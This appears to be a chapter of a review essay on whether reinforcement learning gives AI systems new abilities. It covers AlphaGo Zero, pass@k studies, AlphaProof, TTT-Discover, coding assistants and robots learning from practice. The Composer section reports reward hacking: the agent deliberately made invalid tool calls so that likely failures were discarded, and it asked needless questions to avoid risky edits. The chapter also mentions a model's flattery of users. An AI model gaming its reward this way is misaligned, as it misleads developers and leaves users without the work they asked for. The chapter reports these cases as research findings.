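Go provided the first famous example of a program playing well in a way that people didn't. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on games between strong human players and then had it play against itself. In March 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move, the 37th of the game, that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in 10,000, so a majority vote of human players would never have produced it. AlphaGo chose the move because it looked ahead and judged the resulting positions with a network that had learned from self-play, and it went on to win the game.

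In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore what might follow, and picks a move that is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
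4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the search program's choice and its estimate is closer to the actual result.

The improved network then improves the next search. DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design on human expert games. That network was better at predicting what human experts would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later preferred variations that were new to human players. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

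AlphaGo Zero shows that trial and error can create ability. It began with no skill at Go and became stronger than any person, and some of its ideas were ones no one had had before. In Boden's terms these ideas were exploratory, since the rules of Go stayed the same. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The program could easily play millions of games, the rules determined who won, and its opponent was a copy of itself and so always equally strong.

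*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models differ from Go programs in two important ways. First, a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens, thousands of times in one answer. Second, developers start from a base model, because with so many options a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. The base model's habits make sensible attempts likely, but they may also stop it from trying anything very different, because most attempts that depart from them are nonsense and go unrewarded.

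### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that solves a problem after reward training may have gained a new ability, or it may have become more likely to use one it already had. Researchers try to tell which by giving the base model many attempts at the same problem.

The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the formula used earlier for rare ideas gives

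pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 256, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, so a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt may still have the ability to solve the problem. For p = 0.1%, the chance is only about 23%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems it hadn't been trained on.

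| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can happen at once because training concentrates a model's attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

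Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics. The model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of reasoning was valid. They found the same result in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

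By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked answers, a method called distillation, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each had. So a small model could gain abilities, but in these experiments it gained them from a stronger model that already had them. This supports the sceptics' view that a system learning from users picks up what somebody else knows.

### Replies to the sceptical result

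Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their results. NVIDIA's researchers tested this in 2025 with a method called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL expanded the range of problems that models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. Longer training can't fully explain the expansion, because Yue and colleagues' models solved a narrower range of problems the longer they trained.

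Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that the choice of problems matters more. If a base model can already solve nearly everything in a test within a few hundred attempts, it has little need to learn anything new to earn rewards in training. They therefore made up a task that no model could have seen on the web. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names that change strings of letters. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters and func_15 puts marks around each letter, so func_15(func_16(aab)) gives «a»«b».

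The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned what each function does. It then trained on problems that combined two functions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It never saw a worked example of a combination. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions they had left out of this stage. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although it had trained only on two-function problems.

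The model needed both reward and practice at combining functions to make this gain. A version trained by reward on single functions became very good at them but stayed near zero on combinations of three or more. Another version, trained on the same two-function problems by imitating its own correct answers, never got above 2.6% on three-function problems.

On five-function problems, extra attempts widened the trained model's lead, which was also the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. The model led by about 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On easy problems, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier study. Yuan and colleagues conclude that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a real new skill.

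The model's mistakes changed too. Before reward training, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the combination and computing only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. Some of the skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Practice with strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown.

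*From f(x) and g(x)* therefore gives good evidence that reward training can turn separate skills into a new one. It is weaker evidence that the new skill can be very different from the old ones. Applying five functions in order is harder than applying two, but it's the same kind of task. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that real reasoning is less tidy.

### What the later studies add

Several studies since then have asked when reward training creates new abilities and when it only sharpens existing ones. This is hard to test in ordinary language models, partly because nobody knows everything in their training data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. The researchers knew exactly what the model had been trained on and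 could check each step of its answers. After reward training, the model solved new problems that the original version rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied which combinations a model learns. They drew each Countdown solution as a tree. In (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) = 24, the calculation splits evenly into two halves, while in 2 × (3 + (4 + 5)) = 24, each step sits inside the next. Models trained by reward handled more numbers than they had practised with, as well as tree shapes they hadn't seen. They learned the evenly split shapes first and remained unreliable on shapes like the second example. This uneven progress is hard to explain if training simply makes all of a model's existing answers more likely.

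Models learn to combine skills better by practicing combinations than by practicing each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025) used rewards to train models on individual mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills wasn't enough for the combined tasks.

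The effect also appears in mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69% right after this training, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. These chains mostly test whether a model can carry a result from one known problem to the next, so they don't show that it can invent a method.

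Researchers still disagree about how much a model must be able to do before reward training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that the model must already have the basic skills, which fits Yuan and colleagues' Countdown result. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having all the separate skills was not enough in its experiments with chains of algebra problems. Reward training extended a model's skill from two-part problems to longer ones only if the model had first studied worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, it made no progress.

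The mathematics of training may explain much of the disagreement. In GRPO, a common method that Yuan and colleagues also used, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts per group, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will have at least one success in about a third of its groups, while a model that succeeds one time in 10,000 will have one in fewer than one group in a thousand. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve about 5% of three-function problems before it received any reward for combining functions, so it had some successes to learn from.

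*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much it matters to train on supervised examples first. On four-function string problems, models trained only with rewards stayed below 3%, even with twice the training budget. After training on supervised examples, models reached about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another, and reward training then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%.

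Other work still finds that reward training mostly sharpens existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model had solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. Much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

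These findings are fairly consistent. Reward training sharpens existing abilities when a base model can already solve the practice problems. It can build a new skill when the model has the component skills, the problems require combining them, and the model succeeds often enough for training to reinforce its successes. Nearly all the public experiments used small models, so they provide little evidence of what the much longer training runs at leading laboratories have achieved.

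The distinction also matters less in practice when success was extremely rare before training. The base model completes the ten-step discovery described earlier in only one of every ten billion attempts. Strictly speaking, it can already make the discovery, but it would need too many attempts to be practical. If training raised its success rate on each step from 10% to 90%, it would complete all ten steps in about 35% of attempts.

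*OMEGA* contains the most discouraging result for creativity. Its three kinds of test closely match Boden's kinds of creativity. The hardest kind requires a strategy unlike those the model has practised, and accuracy on it stayed near zero in most settings after reward training. The studies of composition don't counter this result, because they test new arrangements of familiar skills. AlphaGo Zero did go beyond familiar strategies, but it had millions of games to do so.

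### Practising on variants of one problem

A system can get more of this kind of practice by continuing to learn after it is given a hard problem. DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) does this in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean and, like AlphaZero, learns by trial and error. Lean takes the place of the rules of Go, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

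AlphaProof first trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean, and then attempted the test problems. For the hardest of these, it kept training. It generated millions of variants of each problem, tried to prove them and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. If the original problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might concern only even numbers or add a helpful assumption. An attempt at the original problem almost never earns a reward, but some variants are easy enough to solve at once, and the system can use what it learns from them to solve harder ones.

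At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as the first silver-medal standard by an AI. AlphaProof practiced on variants of the problems and needed up to three days for some, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, the formal language AlphaProof used.

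Olympiad problems also have known solutions. AlphaProof's success showed that a system could learn to solve a problem it had failed at, but the answers weren't new to mathematics.

### Setting records by learning during the search

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied the idea to problems where nobody knew the best answer. Earlier systems such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve kept a list of their best attempts and showed them to a frozen model, which tried to improve on them. Their method, TTT-Discover, also changes the model's weights as it works on the problem.

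Paul Erdős posed one of its problems in 1955. You divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, and subtract every number in B from every number in A. The goal is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results, so the second division is better. For very large n, the smallest possible count is some fraction of n that nobody knows exactly. Any good division proves an upper limit on that fraction.

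For each problem, TTT-Discover follows the same procedure:

1. It picks eight starting points from its list of earlier solutions.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each, and writes a program every time.
3. A computer runs the programs and scores the results.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights, and the new solutions go on the list.
5. The process repeats 50 times, which makes 25,600 attempts.

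Two changes adapt ordinary reward training to this purpose. Normally a developer wants a model that does well on average, but here a single record is enough. The method therefore gives an attempt with reward R a weight of

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point),

and strengthens attempts whose weight is above 1. Suppose that four attempts score 0, 2, 2 and 3. Ordinary training compares each score with the average of 1.75, so it strengthens both of the middling attempts as well as the best one. With β = 3, the weights are about 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.6, so training strengthens only the best. The method adjusts β as it goes along, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one stops distinguishing between attempts when improvements become small.

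The other change is in how the method chooses a solution to start from. It favours solutions that have led to the best later result, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Without the bonus, it might spend the whole run refining one early success.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained only an adapter. A typical run cost about $500. The table gives their main results.

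| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Speed of a program on an A100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 4,531 | None | 2,198 |
| The same on an H100 chip | Lower | 1,371 | None | 1,161 |
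| Past programming contest, geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Past programming contest, scheduling | Higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

It set records on all of these except the second inequality. It only matched the best known results on two other tasks, packing circles into a square and speeding up a different chip program. Some of the records were tiny improvements, such as the 65 points out of more than half a million in the geometry contest.

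On Erdős's problem, the best of 25,600 independent attempts by a frozen copy of the model scored 0.380906, which was already better than AlphaEvolve's record. So more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement on that record required no learning. On the cell data, an evolutionary search with a frozen model scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover's 0.71.

Learning made much more difference to the chip program. The table shows the best times on an H100 chip from a comparison in which the researchers switched off parts of the method. These times differ slightly from the official ones because the researchers measured them with their own equipment.

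| Method | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, frozen model | 5,352 |
| Learning, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Building on earlier solutions, frozen model | 2,061 |
| Both learning and building on earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Only the combination beat the best human. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. Still, this is the right comparison to test a claim about learning, because the model and the number of attempts stay the same while learning is switched on or off.

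TTT-Discover is the nearest proven case of ongoing learning leading to something new. Nobody had the answers, so no teacher could have passed them on, and on at least one problem the weight changes took the system from well behind the best human to ahead. AlphaGo Zero's discoveries were more surprising, but it made them during long training before anyone used it. Current frontier models have produced more important mathematics, but nobody has published a comparison that shows whether changes to their weights during the work made a difference.

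The solutions vary in how new they are. The best human answer to Erdős's problem used a pattern of 51 steps, AlphaEvolve's used a symmetrical pattern of 95, and TTT-Discover's used an asymmetrical pattern of 600. The organisers of the chip competition said TTT-Discover's program followed a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. Both results count as exploratory creativity, since people had chosen the problems and the measure of success.

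The system also learns only to solve the problem it is given. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a special form of continual learning whose aim is one great solution, so the trained model doesn't need to be good at anything else. The later *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model to suggest broad changes of approach, while a larger model writes the solutions. Training this way takes less compute, and a small model that gives strategic advice might be easier to reuse, but the method is still meant to solve a single problem.

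### Why the check matters

With an automatic check, a run of 25,600 attempts costs $500, or about two cents per attempt. If a specialist had to spend ten minutes judging each one, the run would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work.

The check also has to be reliable, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose a faulty check accepts one bad answer in 10,000. A run of this size would contain two or three false successes even if the model learned nothing, and training would then make similar ones more common. This risk is very low in the overlap problem. The mathematician Davide Torlo, who reviewed the results, said anyone can confirm the new limit by calculating the value for the pattern the system found.

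It also helps if the score shows how good an attempt is. A program that takes 1,900 microseconds is better than one that takes 2,000, so the system can learn from small improvements long before it sets a record. By contrast, a proof that Lean rejects gets no credit, however close it was. TTT-Discover can't yet handle such yes-or-no rewards, and AlphaProof needed easier variants of its problems to work around them.

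The check used on the cell data measures only part of what people want. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, called the new method a simple improvement that does better on key measures. But he warned that higher scores may not help biologists learn anything new, and said that only tests on real biological questions could show whether they do. Those tests take far longer than the 400 seconds the system allowed for each attempt.

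## What deployed systems have gained from their own use

AlphaProof and TTT-Discover could learn from thousands of attempts because a computer checked each one exactly. Products in everyday use rarely have such a check, so their developers have to judge whether the system did well from the suggestions people accept, the code they keep and the complaints they type. The best public measurements of what a system gains this way come from code editors and robots.

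### Suggestions for programmers

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the next edit is impossible to predict, so the system should sometimes show nothing. GitHub Copilot, an older rival, used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

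With the simplified reward described earlier, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

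The resulting model, which became Cursor's default in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Nearly all the gain came from making fewer suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49.

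That makes the editor more pleasant to use, but it isn't evidence that the model can write anything it couldn't before. Jackson and colleagues also compare the new model only with the previous one, so the gain would include the effects of any other changes between the two.

Tencent's code editor learns from what programmers end up writing. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from more than 10,000 of the company's developers, who each triggered about 273 completion requests a day. For each request, the system records the text before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever is now between those two passages as the correct answer to the original request. A larger language model trims this answer to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. A small model with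 6.7 billion weights then learns to produce the result directly, by ordinary imitation of what users wrote.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of their code that the AI wrote | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Suggestions that outside users accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of their code that the AI wrote | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The model was trained on data from Tencent's own staff, so to get these results with outside users it must have learned something more general than one company's habits. But the internal figures cover five months in which the team kept improving how it selected, trimmed and mixed the data, and most of its experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. The rise therefore reflects better engineering at least as much as growing experience. The team chose the data mix using A/B tests, which give different users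 different versions at the same time, but it describes no such tests for the overall gains. Some of the rise could therefore come from changes in the editor or in who was using it.

The rate at which Tencent's developers accepted the AI's suggestions rose by almost two-fifths, while the AI's share of their code rose by less than a tenth. The AI therefore seems to have made fewer or shorter suggestions, much as Tab did. Its training data included examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing.

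Dong and colleagues also trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 examples of Python code and found that scores kept improving with more data. They conclude that use could drive improvement indefinitely and might one day matter more than pretraining. BLEU scores can't support that conclusion, because they measure how much the model's text overlaps with the programmer's. A perfect score would mean writing exactly what the programmer wrote, including any quick fix the programmer meant to replace later, a problem the team acknowledges. The model might still beat a typical programmer by avoiding mistakes that most programmers don't make, as the chess models in *Transcendence* did in chess.

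### A coding agent that changes every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs than Tab, editing files and running commands at the user's request. Each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches. Cursor's tests before release include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

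In March 2026, they reported A/B test results on Composer 1.5. Such a test rules out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the Echo results. The table compares these results with Tab's and shows how close each signal comes to measuring a consequence.

| Signal | Change | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts a Tab suggestion | +28% | Approval at a glance, usually before the code runs | Whether the code works |
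| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% | A decision the user can make after trying the code | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
| User sends a dissatisfied message | −3.13% | Disapproval of a result the user has seen | Mistakes the user doesn't notice |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | A physical quantity | Quality |

Whether an edit stays in the codebase is the closest signal here to a grounded reward, because programmers usually remove code that breaks their program. But it also depends partly on how carefully they check the code. Waiting time is fully objective, but reducing it is an improvement only if the answers remain just as good.

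The gains are modest. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed in place before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that number to about 82. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. A small gain would matter a great deal if every few cycles produced another, but we can't tell from these results whether that happens.

Composer also learned to cheat in two ways that exploited how Cursor calculated its reward. The first involved tool calls, which the agent often has to make, for example to read a file. At first, the developers discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. If success earned 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.2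 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call would earn 0. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Needless questions were harder to deal with, because a good agent should sometimes ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

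Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes cheating easier to expose. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but a real user notices that the work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. That is plausible for cheating that annoys people. But the company caught the needless questions through its own monitoring, and users wouldn't complain about cheating that pleases them, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

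Cursor now gets feedback on most edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so users will give feedback less often, but on finished results. That would bring the reward closer to a real consequence but leave much less data to learn from. Patel's critics can raise the same difficulty against learning most jobs through deployment. The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would learn how one company writes code, the kind of gain the sceptics expect.

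### Conversations and games

Chatbot users often respond to an answer with another message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model from these follow-up messages. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model can usually infer from the complaint what it should have written. The method uses self-distillation to train the model to answer that way in the first place.

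They trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations from a collection chosen for its corrections, complaints and requests for changes. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of conversations picked at random. Its scores were as follows:

| Test | Before | After chosen conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of answers (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
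| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The chosen conversations, about 3% of the full collection, slightly improved results on every test. Most of the benefit disappeared when the training data was an ordinary sample of what people type. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general quality but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

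The creative writing result is interesting because few of these studies measure creative writing. However, the 2.5-point gain is weak evidence of better writing, because another language model judged the writing and the Qwen models may just have learned to produce what that model scores highly. The Qwen models also learned from users' reactions to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, rather than to their own answers. The study therefore tests whether chat records contain useful lessons, and no product in it improved through its own use.

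Kleine Buening and colleagues found much larger gains when they trained a model to suit one person. A language model played a user who liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. In another run, the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real people might be harder to satisfy.

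For comparison, the researchers gave the original model a full description of the user's taste in its context. The trained model did about as well, and sometimes better. So most of what it learned from hundreds of exchanges would have fitted into a short note. This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim about fit, at least for lessons about style.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied learning from the effects of actions. Their models played two small grid games without knowing the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a board of nine squares while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a board of 36 squares. The models saw what each move did and wrote down lessons from their games. The researchers then trained them to play without these notes as they would with them.

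| How often the model won | Sokoban | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| With no experience | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| With its own lessons in its context | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| After training on those lessons | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Raw records of past games helped much less than lessons. With the records in its context, the Sokoban model won 10.9% of games, and after training on them it won 7.8%, hardly more than at the start. In Frozen Lake, a small model gained more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, with which it reached only 22.7%. The Microsoft researchers suggest that the larger model's advice relied on strategies the smaller one couldn't carry out. This gives some support to Sutton's view that a system learns best from its own experience.

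The scores are still very low. An adult who knew the rules would almost never lose on a board of nine squares. The games can also be restarted at any time, so they lack the main difficulty of learning in a workplace, where events happen once.

### Robots that practise on real equipment

The case for learning from real experience is stronger for robots than for coding agents, because cloth, liquids and sticky cardboard are hard to simulate. The results are also clearer, since a box is either assembled or not. In November 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence announced Recap, a method for training a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model first imitates people who operate the robot by remote control. Then it attempts the job itself, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it goes wrong, and a person marks each attempt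 as a success or a failure.

A single mark for a ten-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains another network to estimate how many steps remain until the job is done. Suppose it estimates 300 steps, the robot moves for 50 steps, and the new estimate is 220. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of +30. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the new estimate is 280, the advantage is 20 − 50 = −30. During training, each movement is labelled good if its advantage exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise. The model that controls the robot learns from both kinds, and in use it is always instructed to produce the good kind.

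Adding real-world practice to the robots' training more than doubled the number of jobs they completed successfully per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. The baseline was a version of the model that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from its own practice, so the comparison is close to the frozen-copy test described at the start. The robots also did better on T-shirts and shorts when they learned from their own attempts as well as from demonstrations and corrections.

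The robots practised little by the standards of training by reward. In each of two rounds of T-shirt folding, four robots made 300 attempts with no human corrections, and the number of shirts they folded per hour rose by 50% overall. Amin and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which required the collar to be centred and facing up, and started every attempt from a position in which the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

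This counts as learning from deployment only in a loose sense. The robots practised in the settings where they would work, and one version assembled boxes for real factory packaging. But staff had to reset the scene and label the results, and the developers trained a separate specialist model for each task.

Physical Intelligence later shortened the practice. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that adjusts the movements of a large, frozen model. The small network learns on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates a second, and handles only the most delicate part of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. On one task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, 15 minutes of robot data were enough for a large improvement, though the whole session took two hours. Practice cut the median attempt from 228 time steps to 66, compared with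 146 for people operating the robot. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data.

### Learning from a fleet

A group of robots can gather experience faster than one. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot maker AgiBot and its partners used 16 two-armed robots to train one model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. Some tasks took three to five minutes, and the model received a reward only when it finished one successfully. It reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice.

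*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a larger trial, with up to 96 robots. After learning from human demonstrations and corrections, the robots improved by imitating their own successes. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of video from shortly before the end of the attempt, searched successful attempts for similar-looking moments, and gave those moments extra weight in training. A robot that fumbled a phone could therefore learn from one that had handled the same situation well.

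The success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with failures falling from 25 to 2 in 120 trials of each version. The researchers ran these trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same kind. Across all five tasks, the final success rates were between 93.3% and 99.2%. When each robot practised for the same time, larger fleets generally did better because they collected more experience.

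This is a small working example of the pooling that Patel's argument depends on. The robots send their recordings to one place and a single model trains on all of them, so nobody has to merge separately updated sets of weights. But copies that practise the same job mainly become more reliable at it. AgiBot's shared model is closer to what Patel has in mind, though it covers eight tasks rather than every occupation. Companies may also refuse to share recordings of their work, a problem that doesn't arise when one organisation owns all the robots.

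Training before release is also improving. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported in April that one general model could match specialist models the company had tuned for particular tasks, and could do some tasks absent from its training data. If that data included recordings of the specialists practicing, their gains from practice passed into a shared model. If not, broader training before release matched those gains within a few months.

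### Whether any system passed an expert

The cable-plugging robot comes closest to surpassing human ability. After unscripted practice, it became faster than both its earlier version and the people who had taught it. But those people taught it by remote control, which adds delay and makes it harder to see, so operators tend to move slowly and carefully. A technician plugging in the cable by hand would be much harder to beat, and Physical Intelligence doesn't report that comparison. Amin and colleagues also say practice can make a robot faster than remote control, but their main results include no human times.

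The robot's practised movements may well be ones that no operator had shown it. In Boden's terms that is exploration on a very small scale, since the task and the measure of success stayed the same. Still, it shows that learning from consequences can make a system faster than its demonstrators, which would have been difficult to achieve by imitation alone.

None of the studies of coding products compared the system with an expert programmer. For Tab and Echo, a suggestion succeeds when it matches what the programmer wanted or went on to write, so surprising suggestions rarely count as successes. Composer has more freedom. It could find a better algorithm than its user would have, the user could keep it because the program ran faster, and training would then make similar solutions more likely. No published example shows this happening, but that is only weak evidence that it can't, because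 Cursor sells an editor and measured customer satisfaction. The company could test for new abilities by giving an old version and a much-updated one many attempts each at the same unsolved problems, with automatic checks of their solutions.

### General-purpose models

The makers of the leading general models have been more cautious than Cursor. Lawfare reported in early 2026 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Later that year, Gradient Flow found that learning still largely stops at deployment, and that a system is often no better on its 500th day than on its first, even if it has accumulated records.

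xAI may have moved furthest towards faster updates. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post from a seller of accessories for Tesla cars, reports that in March Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades to the Grok 4.20 model and asked users for feedback. A weekly upgrade isn't necessarily a lesson from use, though. Engineers might read the complaints and fix the faults themselves, or train on new data that has nothing to do with users, and the post gives no figures that would separate these possibilities.

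Other general models could gain a good deal from their users through periodic retraining. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that outsiders know little about when these models change, which makes it nearly impossible to measure what users have contributed.

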